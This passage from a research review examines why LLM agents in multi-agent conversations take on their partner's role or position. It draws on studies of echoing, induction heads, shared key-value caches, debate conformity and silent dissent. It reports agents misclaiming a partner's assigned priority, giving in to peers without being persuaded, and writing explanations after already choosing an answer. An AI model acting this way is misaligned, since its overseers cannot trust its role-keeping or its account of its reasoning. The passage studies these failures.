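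This explanation can't account for every case, since the customer who welcomed Mr. Smith was clearly speaking for the hotel. Researchers could easily test it by putting a label such as "Hotel agent:" before each of the seller's messages, removing the absent human from the instructions, and measuring how much echoing remains.

### Training as a helper

Chat training rewards models for answering questions, giving advice and offering further help, but gives them much less practice at being the person who needs help. On this explanation, a model playing a customer returns to the more familiar helper role, and it appears to copy its partner only because the partner happens to be a helper. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes a broader version of this view, in which a model without a human partner settles into the behaviour that its training reinforced most.

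Shekkizhar and colleagues found that customer agents echoed more than seller agents, as this explanation predicts. However, they tested 22 customers and only three sellers, and they chose the seller models partly because those models rarely echoed. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro played both roles, so comparing each model's echoing across the two roles would be fairer, but the published totals combine all the models.

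In a more telling example from Luo and Laban, a client says it feels overwhelmed by financial planning, and the responder suggests starting with the basics. In its next message, the client asks whether the responder has thought about making a budget. Later it tells the responder "I'm here for you". The responder had been instructed to talk like an ordinary person and not to give structured advice or sound too supportive, so the client's behavior looks more like a return to the usual assistant role than an imitation of its partner. The shift also began on the client's second turn, too early for a long conversation to be the cause.

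*Sell More, Play Less* (2026) gave models the earlier part of recorded sales conversations and had them write only the customer's next message. GPT-4o wrongly took the salesperson's role in 17.4% of these messages. Its own earlier mistakes can't explain this, because all the earlier messages came from the recordings. CustomerLM, a model developed to play customers, took the wrong role in only 8.8%, so suitable training seems to help. But training a model to simulate users evidently doesn't guarantee that it will stay in the customer's role, since UserLM and USP, two other models for simulating users, did worse than GPT-4o, at 21.6% and 18.8%.

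Developers who use models to play users try to stop them from speaking like the assistant. *ISE* (2026), which generates practice conversations for computer-using agents, instructs its simulated user to keep providing information instead of asking for it, because chat models tend to behave like assistants.

Some evidence counts against helper training as a general explanation. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) gave three models sarcastic or cold personas for 100 turns. The sarcastic ones became less hostile and the cold ones warmer, so models do drift back towards their default manner. But Gemini 2.5 Flash kept its sarcastic persona best of the three, even though it echoed its partners the most in the sales conversations. Returning to a default manner and taking the partner's side may be partly separate problems.

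Rewriting the histories nearly eliminated GPT-4o-mini's echoing without changing the model's training. So if helper training caused this model's echoing, it usually did so only when the labels were misleading.

### Feedback from repeated text

If a client gives advice once, both models may treat this as normal for the conversation because it is now in the transcript. The partner might start asking for help in return, which would make further advice seem even more natural. Luo and Laban suggest that small slips grow this way until the two agents sound alike.

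Models are known to repeat earlier text through induction heads, which are attention heads that continue previously seen sequences. If "test" was followed by "7" earlier in the transcript, then at the next "test" an induction head attends to the earlier "7" and makes the model more likely to write "7" again. The head matches words, so this can happen even if the model correctly tracks who wrote the original.

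Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, looked for this in transcripts of three agents talking without a set topic. They first identified induction heads in Llama-3-8B-Instruct by giving it random token sequences twice in a row, so that it could predict the second copy only from the first. They then ran parts of the transcripts through the model and looked for words that had more than one continuation. For example, "test" might usually be followed by "7" but occasionally by "suite".

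The four strongest heads gave an average of 0.214 of their attention to places where the usual continuation had appeared, compared with 0.129 for places with an alternative. Across 759 such cases, the model also scored the usual continuation 3.92 points higher than the alternatives on its logits, the scores that softmax turns into probabilities. For a typical case, this means

P(usual continuation) / P(alternative) = e^3.92 ≈ 50

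The usual continuation was the model's top prediction in 61.1% of cases. The model favoured it more in rounds where the heads attended to it more (r = 0.62). This attention grew slightly over the conversation.

This is good evidence that the heads are active in transcripts from several agents. It doesn't show that the heads cause agents to sound alike, because Kong and colleagues did not switch them off, and a common continuation may be likely for other reasons. The agents in the study had names but no assigned jobs or opposing goals, so they had no role to abandon.

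Kong and colleagues found that conversations between agents narrowed in meaning. In 15 conversations of 1,000 rounds each, the agents kept using new words, but the last 500 rounds stayed close in meaning to the first ten. Human discussions on Reddit covered a wider range than model conversations on the same topics. A similar levelling off occurred when a single model continued from its own text, so the narrowing doesn't require a partner. It also persisted when the researchers adjusted a model's activations to make it less likely to agree. Repetition can therefore narrow a conversation even without imitation or sycophancy.

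The sales conversations give mixed support to the idea that repetition explains echoing. The customer who welcomed Mr. Smith began with nearly the same words the hotel agent had just used to confirm the booking, as one would expect if the model was continuing a familiar sequence. In another example, the harness added the identity reminder to the customer's earlier messages. The customer copied the reminder's heading and text into a new message, including the statement that it was a customer, but still spoke like the hotel.

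In another conversation, however, the seller said it had no details about the battery cells the customer wanted. The customer, running on o3 with high reasoning effort, replied with a formal sales proposal for 100,000 cells at $3.20 each, including delivery terms. The seller's message contained no offer to copy, so a tendency to repeat exact phrases doesn't explain why the customer started selling, though the model might have been following a broader pattern of how such conversations go.

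Llama-3.1-8B is also a problem for this explanation, because it shows that having induction heads isn't enough to make a model echo often. It is a close relative of the model in which Kong and colleagues found the heads, yet it echoed much less in sales than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The rewritten histories raise a similar difficulty, because rewriting changes only the labels. At the start of a conversation, the attention heads can repeat the same phrases in either version. Echoing still fell sharply for GPT-4o-mini, so repetition must depend at least partly on how the model interprets the speaker. Luo and Laban argue that clearer labels stop an early slip from setting a pattern, which would combine the two explanations. They could test this by inserting the same slip into both kinds of history to see which client recovers.

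### Current models and teams

These echoing rates come from older models. Shekkizhar and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier, the newest of which was GPT-5, and Luo and Laban used GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus. A search turned up no echoing rates for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4. GPT-5 echoed much less than GPT-4o, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is also newer than GPT-4o, echoed far more. Kong and colleagues found that conversations also narrowed with GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, but narrowing doesn't measure whether a model would keep to an assigned role.

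The results are also hard to apply to a team like Ada's. A customer and a seller want different things, so a change of sides is fairly easy to spot. Ada, Ben and Cal share a goal, and Ada may have good reasons to talk about test results or customers' complaints. A judge would have to distinguish this from Ada taking over Ben's or Cal's job. It would also have to record which of the two partners Ada was echoing, since a mix of both would suggest general drift rather than confusion about a particular speaker.

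Neither echoing study checked whether an agent that changed sides had lost track of who said what. Researchers could easily test this by asking the customer's model, in neutral words, who offered the room and who accepted it, right after the customer welcomes Mr. Smith. Correct answers would suggest that the model could still tell the speakers apart but spoke as the hotel anyway. With an open model such as Llama-3.1-8B, which echoed in 30% of the medical consultations, researchers could also check whether the self-index appears on the partner's messages just before the agent changes sides.

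## Whether agents adopt a position because they forget whose it was

An agent can adopt a partner's view without adopting the partner's role, as when Ada drops Friday and argues for Monday. Ada's model may have forgotten that Monday was Cal's idea and now treat it as Ada's own. It may also track the source correctly and defer to Cal, or it may have changed position because of Ben's failing test. Clearer labels would help against forgetting but could make deference worse, and a change of position for a good reason needs no remedy.

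Researchers can easily make a model forget whose position was whose when it reads another model's internal memory directly. There is much less evidence of such forgetting when agents read ordinary text, and they often adopt a view while still correctly reporting their own assigned preferences.

### Two copies with linked memories

In *Mine or Yours?*, the study of linked agents mentioned earlier, two copies of one model read private cards about choosing a delivery service. In the paper's example, a copy called Lambda has to choose the fastest service and a copy called Theta the most reliable. Both cards also state the priority of a third person, Robin, who takes no part in the choice. Only Lambda's card mentions a $6 surcharge for parcels sent on Thursdays. While Theta reflected on its choice and answered questions, its attention heads could also read Lambda's key-value cache.

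*Mine or Yours?* reports 600 such episodes each for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, with varying names, priorities and surcharges. The receiving copy gave the partner's surcharge every time, so the link did transmit the content. When asked which priority it had been assigned at the start, the copy named the partner's in 49.3% of answers with Qwen and 49.1% with Llama, but never did so without the link.

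The false memory can be detailed. In one episode, Theta first chose a plan for its reliability. With a stronger link, it then wrote that it had chosen the fastest plan because speed mattered most to it, and it gave Lambda's code word as its own. The linked memory included the owner's name. Rewriting Lambda's card in the third person, so that it said what "Participant Lambda" was assigned, only slightly reduced how often Qwen misclaimed the priority, from 52.3% of answers with the ordinary card to 47.8% in the same set of episodes.

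### Why the rate is close to 50%

With the link open, each attention head combines what it would read from the two memories:

o = o_own + β (o_par − o_own)

β = w Z_par / (Z_own + w Z_par)

Here o_own is what the head would retrieve from its own memory alone, and o_par is what it would retrieve from the partner's alone. Z_own and Z_par are the total attention weights on each memory before scaling, and w is the extra weight on the partner's memory. The result, β, is the partner's share of the head's attention.

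If both memories match the query equally well, Z_own and Z_par are equal and can both be set to 1. β is then 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 at single weight (w = 1) and 2/(1 + 2) = 2/3 at double weight (w = 2). If the partner's memory matches only half as well (Z_par = 0.5), β is 1/3 at single weight and 1/2 at double weight. Doubling the weight raised misclaiming to 95.8% in Qwen and 85.1% in Llama.

The receiver misclaims half the time because, in this experiment, each priority belongs to the receiver as often as to the partner. The measured attention shares don't fit the explanation that β is one half. At single weight, Llama gave the partner's memory 35% of its attention on average while answering the question about its assignment.

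Suppose a model ignores ownership and simply prefers some priorities, naming reliability over speed 80% of the time (an invented figure). When the partner holds reliability, the model misclaims in 80% of answers. When the receiver holds it, the model misclaims in 20%. The average is 50%, and the same is true for any preference p, as long as the model always names one of the two:

(p + (1 − p)) / 2 = 1/2

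A model that favoured its own card would score below 50%. The two rates for mirrored episodes added up to 0.99 in Qwen and 0.98 in Llama, almost exactly the 1.00 expected if the models ignored ownership. For example, Qwen rejected "lowest cost" in 78% to 90% of answers, whichever copy held it.

### Using a priority and claiming it

In the main version of the link, the partner's memory has the same token positions as the receiver's own. Some systems instead put a shared cache in front of the receiver's memory. Putting the partner's memory there cut misclaiming to 5.0% in Qwen but only to 43.4% in Llama.

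The lower rate in Qwen did not come from better attribution, which would also have improved its answers about the partner's priority. When asked which priority the partner had been assigned, Qwen answered correctly in 12.8% of cases after the move, down from 17.3%, and Llama in 31.5%, down from 41.0%. Both models named Robin's priority more often instead. The move seems only to have made the partner's priority a less likely answer to either question.

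The receiver could also get the partner's thoughts as text, in a short message after the receiver's card. When the message named the partner, neither model ever misclaimed the priority, and they credited it to the partner in 95.2% (Qwen) and 86.6% (Llama) of answers. Without a name, Qwen misclaimed it in 14.6% of answers and Llama never did. The table compares these results with answers to a separate question about which priority the receiver was currently using.

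| How the partner's content arrived | Model | Claims the partner's priority as its original assignment | Says it is now using the partner's priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache at the same positions | Qwen | 49.3% | 48.4% |
| Cache at the same positions | Llama | 49.1% | 49.5% |
| Cache in front | Qwen | 5.0% | 6.5% |
| Cache in front | Llama | 43.4% | 5.8% |
| Unsigned text message | Qwen | 14.6% | 43% |
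| Unsigned text message | Llama | 0% | 42% |

Llama's results show that adoption and forgetting can each occur without the other. After an unsigned message, Llama often adopted its partner's priority but never mistook that priority for its own assignment. With the cache in front, it often made this mistake but rarely adopted the priority. Even if Qwen adopted the priority every time it made this mistake after an unsigned message, at least 28 percentage points of its adoption rate would not involve the mistake.

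### Why a linked cache is not a transcript

In a shared transcript, Ada's model reads Cal's message itself, after Ada's instructions and Cal's label, so the keys and values it computes can reflect that the words are Cal's. In the linked experiment, the receiver was given keys and values that the partner's copy had computed while reading a card addressed to "you". In the main version, these lay on top of the receiver's own card. A transcript also doesn't normally include another agent's private instructions.

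The rates near 50% therefore suggest a risk for systems that pass caches between models. The results for messages sent as text are more relevant to transcripts, although they come from only two small models, tested with one partner and one short message.

A test of source memory in ordinary text also found little forgetting. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every model tested recognised words it had generated itself 100% of the time. Models were less reliable about words from outside. Gemma3-12b was right in 47.9% of cases in one set-up, which is no better than chance, but much of this error came from misreading the word. Without such misreadings, its estimated accuracy was 90.9%. The perfect scores were possible because the model's own word was still in its input. Messages in a shared transcript also stay in the input until the harness deletes or summarises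 them.

### Debates with and without ownership labels

Experiments on debate give better evidence about deference. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, had agents answer a question alone, read one other agent's answer alongside their own, and answer again. They looked at cases where the two answers differed and defined two rates:

conformity = P(new answer = the peer's previous answer | the two previous answers differed)

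obstinacy = P(new answer = the agent's own previous answer | the two previous answers differed)

The rates don't have to add up to 100%, because an agent can switch to a third answer. The standard prompt labelled the agent's own answer as its "most recent opinion" and the other as another agent's, without using personal names. The anonymised prompt presented both as numbered agents' opinions in random order. The table gives the results for exam questions in professional medicine.

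| Model | Conformity, with labels | Obstinacy, with labels | Conformity, no labels | Obstinacy, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 80.0% | 19.2% | 51.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.9% | 27.4% | 49.8% | 47.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 61.8% | 38.2% | 50.9% | 47.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.3% | 39.2% | 39.2% | 54.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.4% | 48.6% | 40.8% | 47.5% |

The same five models also answered graduate-level science questions, school maths problems and questions about how a text continues. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, the labels shifted agents towards the peer's answer. The exceptions were Mistral-7B on medicine and maths.

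The effect of the labels shows that the agents use information about who gave each answer. Both prompts contained the same kinds of answers and arguments, so removing the labels would not have affected a model that had already lost track of whose answer was whose. Qwen2.5-32B adopted the peer's answer far less often without the labels. An agent that has forgotten who said what is in much the same position as one that never saw the labels, so forgetting would have reduced adoption in these debates.

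Choi and colleagues separate the agent's prior beliefs from the weight it gives each source:

conformity − obstinacy = ((b_peer − b_own) + (w_peer − w_own)) / T

Here b is the agent's prior belief in an answer, w is the weight it gives to the agent who proposed it, and T is the sum of all its beliefs and weights. In an invented example, Ada proposes Friday and Cal proposes Monday. Ada's prior belief is 3 for Friday and 2 for Monday, and it gives a weight of 1 to its own message and 4 to Cal's, so T is 10. Ada then chooses Monday with a probability of (2 + 4)/10 = 60% and Friday with a probability of 40%, even though its prior belief in Friday was stronger. If each message had a weight of 2.5 instead, the probability of Monday would fall to 45%, a difference due entirely to weighting the messages by who sent them.

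The size of the effect is uncertain for two reasons. The standard prompt always put the agent's own answer first, so some of the apparent preference for the peer's answer may be a preference for whichever answer comes last. The prompt also ended by asking the agent to consider "these agents' opinions", which an agent could take to mean only the others'. The roughly equal rates without labels are not very surprising, because all the agents were copies of one model and the order was random, so an agent had little basis for favouring its own answer.

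### The same text under another label

In a later study, *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) controlled for order and found the opposite bias. They swapped the text labelled as the agent's own answer with the text labelled as a peer's, without changing the wording of either. They did this both with the agent's own answer before the peers' messages and with it after them. They then measured how strongly the model preferred one answer to the other if it had to answer immediately.

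When a text had the agent's own label, the odds of choosing its answer rose by a factor of about 2.1 in Qwen3.5-9B (0.75 logits), 3.0 in Llama-3.1-8B (1.09 logits) and 3.7 in Gemma-4-E4B (1.30 logits). Moving the text to the other position changed the preference by at most 0.03 logits.

Llama-3.1-8B was in both studies, so the choice of model can't explain the disagreement. The wording of the prompts might explain it, and so might the timing, since Choi and colleagues let agents write out their reasoning before answering. The newer experiment is the better test of the label itself, because it varies labels and order separately. In that experiment, labels mattered a good deal, but they made agents favour text labelled as their own.

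Forgetting who made a request could lead Ada to adopt it. If the harness put Cal's request under Ada's assistant tag, or if Ada's model misread a correct label, the request would gain the extra weight that Ada's own messages normally get. The experiment shows that this mix-up would matter, but not that models make it when the labels are right.

Batra and colleagues also varied how the prompt described the peer. Changing its stated track record from poor to strong increased the preference for its answer by 0.56 logits in Qwen, 0.88 in Llama and 1.91 in Gemma. Changing it from an ordinary member of the public to a tenured professor had a much smaller effect, at 0.08, 0.01 and 0.79 logits. Agents can only weigh a message by its source's record if they connect the message to that source, so this too is evidence that they defer to a peer while still tracking whose answer it is. Deferring more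 to a peer with a better record is also fairly sensible.

### Changes without peers, and changes for reasons

Agents sometimes change position for reasons unrelated to the other agents. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) took multiple-choice questions on which five GPT-4o agents disagreed and had each agent answer again under three conditions: reconsidering alone, seeing only the others' answers, and seeing their answers and reasoning. The table sorts the 5,200 agent-question pairs by the results.

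| Result | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer when reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 37.0% |
| Stable alone, but adopted a peer's answer after seeing only the answers | 960 | 18.5% |
| Stable in both of those conditions, but adopted a peer's answer after seeing the reasoning | 487 | 9.4% |
| Never changed | 1,687 | 32.4% |
| Other patterns | 143 | 2.8% |

Without the first condition, a researcher would have counted many of those 1,923 cases as peer influence. The size of this group depends heavily on the model. On the same benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers without seeing its peers, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%.

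Of the agents that were stable on their own, 29.3% adopted a peer's answer that came with no argument. This looks like deference, but it can also be reasonable, because disagreement from an equally capable agent is evidence. These changes corrected an error in 349 cases and introduced one in 295. In the rest, the agent moved from one wrong answer to another.

The 487 cases in the third row come closest to persuasion. Reasoning turned wrong answers into right ones in 146 cases and right answers into wrong ones in 166, so persuasion did not reliably make answers more accurate. Batra and colleagues likewise found that arguments have more influence than bare answers. In Qwen3.5-9B, a peer's reasoning without its final answer moved the preference by 1.31 logits, and the final answer alone moved it by 0.59.

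An agent's explanation of why it changed its answer is weak evidence of the cause. When Batra and colleagues made Qwen3.5-9B answer after reading its peers but before writing anything, it already gave its eventual new answer in 65.4% of the cases where it changed, compared with 22.3% when it reconsidered alone. In many debates, the model seems to write its reasons after it has settled on an answer. The peers' arguments may still have persuaded it while it read them.

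### Giving in and keeping the premise

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked for traces of the original answer inside agents that had given in to other agents. Each question required an intermediate step that nobody in the transcript stated. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands, a model has to work out that the country is Spain. The agent first answered correctly. Three scripted agents then asserted the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the agent answered again.

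At that moment, the researchers applied the Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle layers into words the model is disposed to produce later. They measured how often "Spain" was among the top 100 words and subtracted the same figure for an unrelated country. In a second version, they replaced the agent's earlier answer in the transcript with a note that it had submitted one.

| Model | Gave in, earlier answer visible | Gave in, earlier answer hidden | Original premise above control, visible | Original premise above control, hidden |
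|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 85 points | 43 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 22 points | 29 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 24 points | 37 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 3 points | 25 points |

Hiding an agent's own answer creates one form of forgetting, because the agent can still see who made the other claims but not what it said itself. Three of the four models gave in more often when their answer was hidden, and Qwen3.5-4B gave in on most questions instead of a few. Llama gave in less often, so the effect isn't general. This is still the best evidence from ordinary text that losing part of the record can lead an agent to adopt a position. A harness that deleted or summarised Ada's proposal could have the same effect.

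The last two columns suggest that many agents gave in without being persuaded. The scripted agents offered no reasons, and the models that repeated the scripted agents' answer still represented the premise of the correct answer. In Qwen3.5-4B, strengthening the activations for the original premise brought back the original answer in up to 41% of tests, compared with 8% for an unrelated premise. The same edit had no effect in Gemma or Llama.

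A model can represent a premise without believing it, though, since it can work out "Spain" from the question and do nothing with it. A low reading is even harder to interpret. When a coordinator ordered agents to give a certain answer whatever they believed, the original premise almost disappeared in three of the models, although they were plainly just complying. Llama's 3 points therefore don't show that it was persuaded. Ni and Zou also note earlier work in which part of the apparent conformity occurred without any speaker, perhaps because repeating an answer makes a model more likely to give it, which would be neither forgetting nor deference.

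### Agreement without a change of position

Agents can say they agree with each other without changing their positions, so there may be no change to explain. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three agents discuss 50 opinion questions on political and social issues, using recent models that included three from the GPT-5.6 family and Qwen3.8-27B. Under friendly instructions, 71% to 96% of replies reported strong agreement with the previous speaker, compared with 10% to 19% under hostile instructions. But in every group, agents ended with the option they started with in 92% to 97% of comparisons.

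Ada may write "I agree with Cal's concerns" and still choose Friday when asked for a date. The low rate of change suggests that adoption is less common in some current systems than the older debate studies imply, though opinion questions have no correct answer for agents to converge on. Changing from Friday to Monday because a test failed is different, since the agent is responding to evidence.

### A test that separates the explanations

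*Mine or Yours?* comes closest to a full test, because it asks separately what the receiver was assigned, what it uses now and what its partner was assigned. To apply the idea to a shared transcript, researchers could collect many discussions in which Ada moves from Friday to Monday and go back to the point just before Ada's change. They would then do the following for each one:

1. Run Ada's turn again without the messages that followed Ada's proposal. If Ada drops Friday just as often, the other agents didn't cause the change.
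2. Make separate copies of the conversation and ask in neutral words who first proposed Monday and what Ada proposed before. The questions need their own copies so that they can't remind the model of the answer before it chooses a date. Ask them again in new copies after the change.
3. Repair the labels, giving each message the correct tag and name, and run the turn again. If they were already correct, make them more prominent, for instance by repeating the name at the end of each message.
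4. Remove the labels and run it again, with the messages in several orders so that order can't pass for an effect of ownership.
5. Restore the original labels, delete Ben's report and any other reasons for a delay, and run it with only Cal's bare request.

The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only cause. All the figures are invented, and only the pattern matters.

| Measurement (invented figures) | Ada forgets whose view it was | Ada defers to Cal | The reasons persuade Ada |
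|---|---|---|---|
| Says that Ada first proposed Monday | 70% | 5% | 5% |
| Gets Ada's own earlier proposal wrong | 60% | 5% | 5% |
| Adopts Monday with the original labels | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Adopts Monday with repaired labels | 10% | 45% | 40% |
| Adopts Monday without labels | 45% | 15% | 40% |
| Adopts Monday without the reasons | 40% | 40% | 10% |

If forgetting is the cause, Ada should answer the questions wrongly, and clear labels should make Ada adopt Monday less often. If Ada defers, Ada should answer correctly, and removing the labels should reduce adoption. If the reasons persuade Ada, labels should make little difference. About 50 different transcripts per condition would usually be enough to detect a fall in adoption from 40% to 15%.

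Real results will probably be mixed, and no single row is decisive. For example, adoption might rise without labels even if Ada had not been forgetting whose position it was. Models that give extra weight to their own words, like those of Batra and colleagues, would lose that protection against adopting another agent's position when the labels disappear. The questions in the second step can distinguish these cases, because such a model would answer them correctly with the labels present.

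Answers to questions can also mislead, because a model may look up the owner only when asked. *XYEval* (2026) includes a measure of ownership that doesn't rely on questions. A second model reads an agent's reasoning and extracts every passage in which the agent claims an idea or a mistake as its own, or credits an idea to the user. This method would need a category for each agent on Ada's team. The passages show how Ada describes the idea's origin, but Ada's model may write them after it has already settled on Monday. With an open model, researchers could also add the self-index to Cal's request, keeping the text and labels the same, and see whether adoption rises.

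With three agents, the scoring should also distinguish between two wrong answers to "Who first proposed Monday?" If Ada's model answers "Ada", it has credited Ada with another agent's idea, as the forgetting explanation requires. If it answers "Ben", it has named the wrong speaker but still attributed the idea to someone else, so it may be deferring to the wrong agent.
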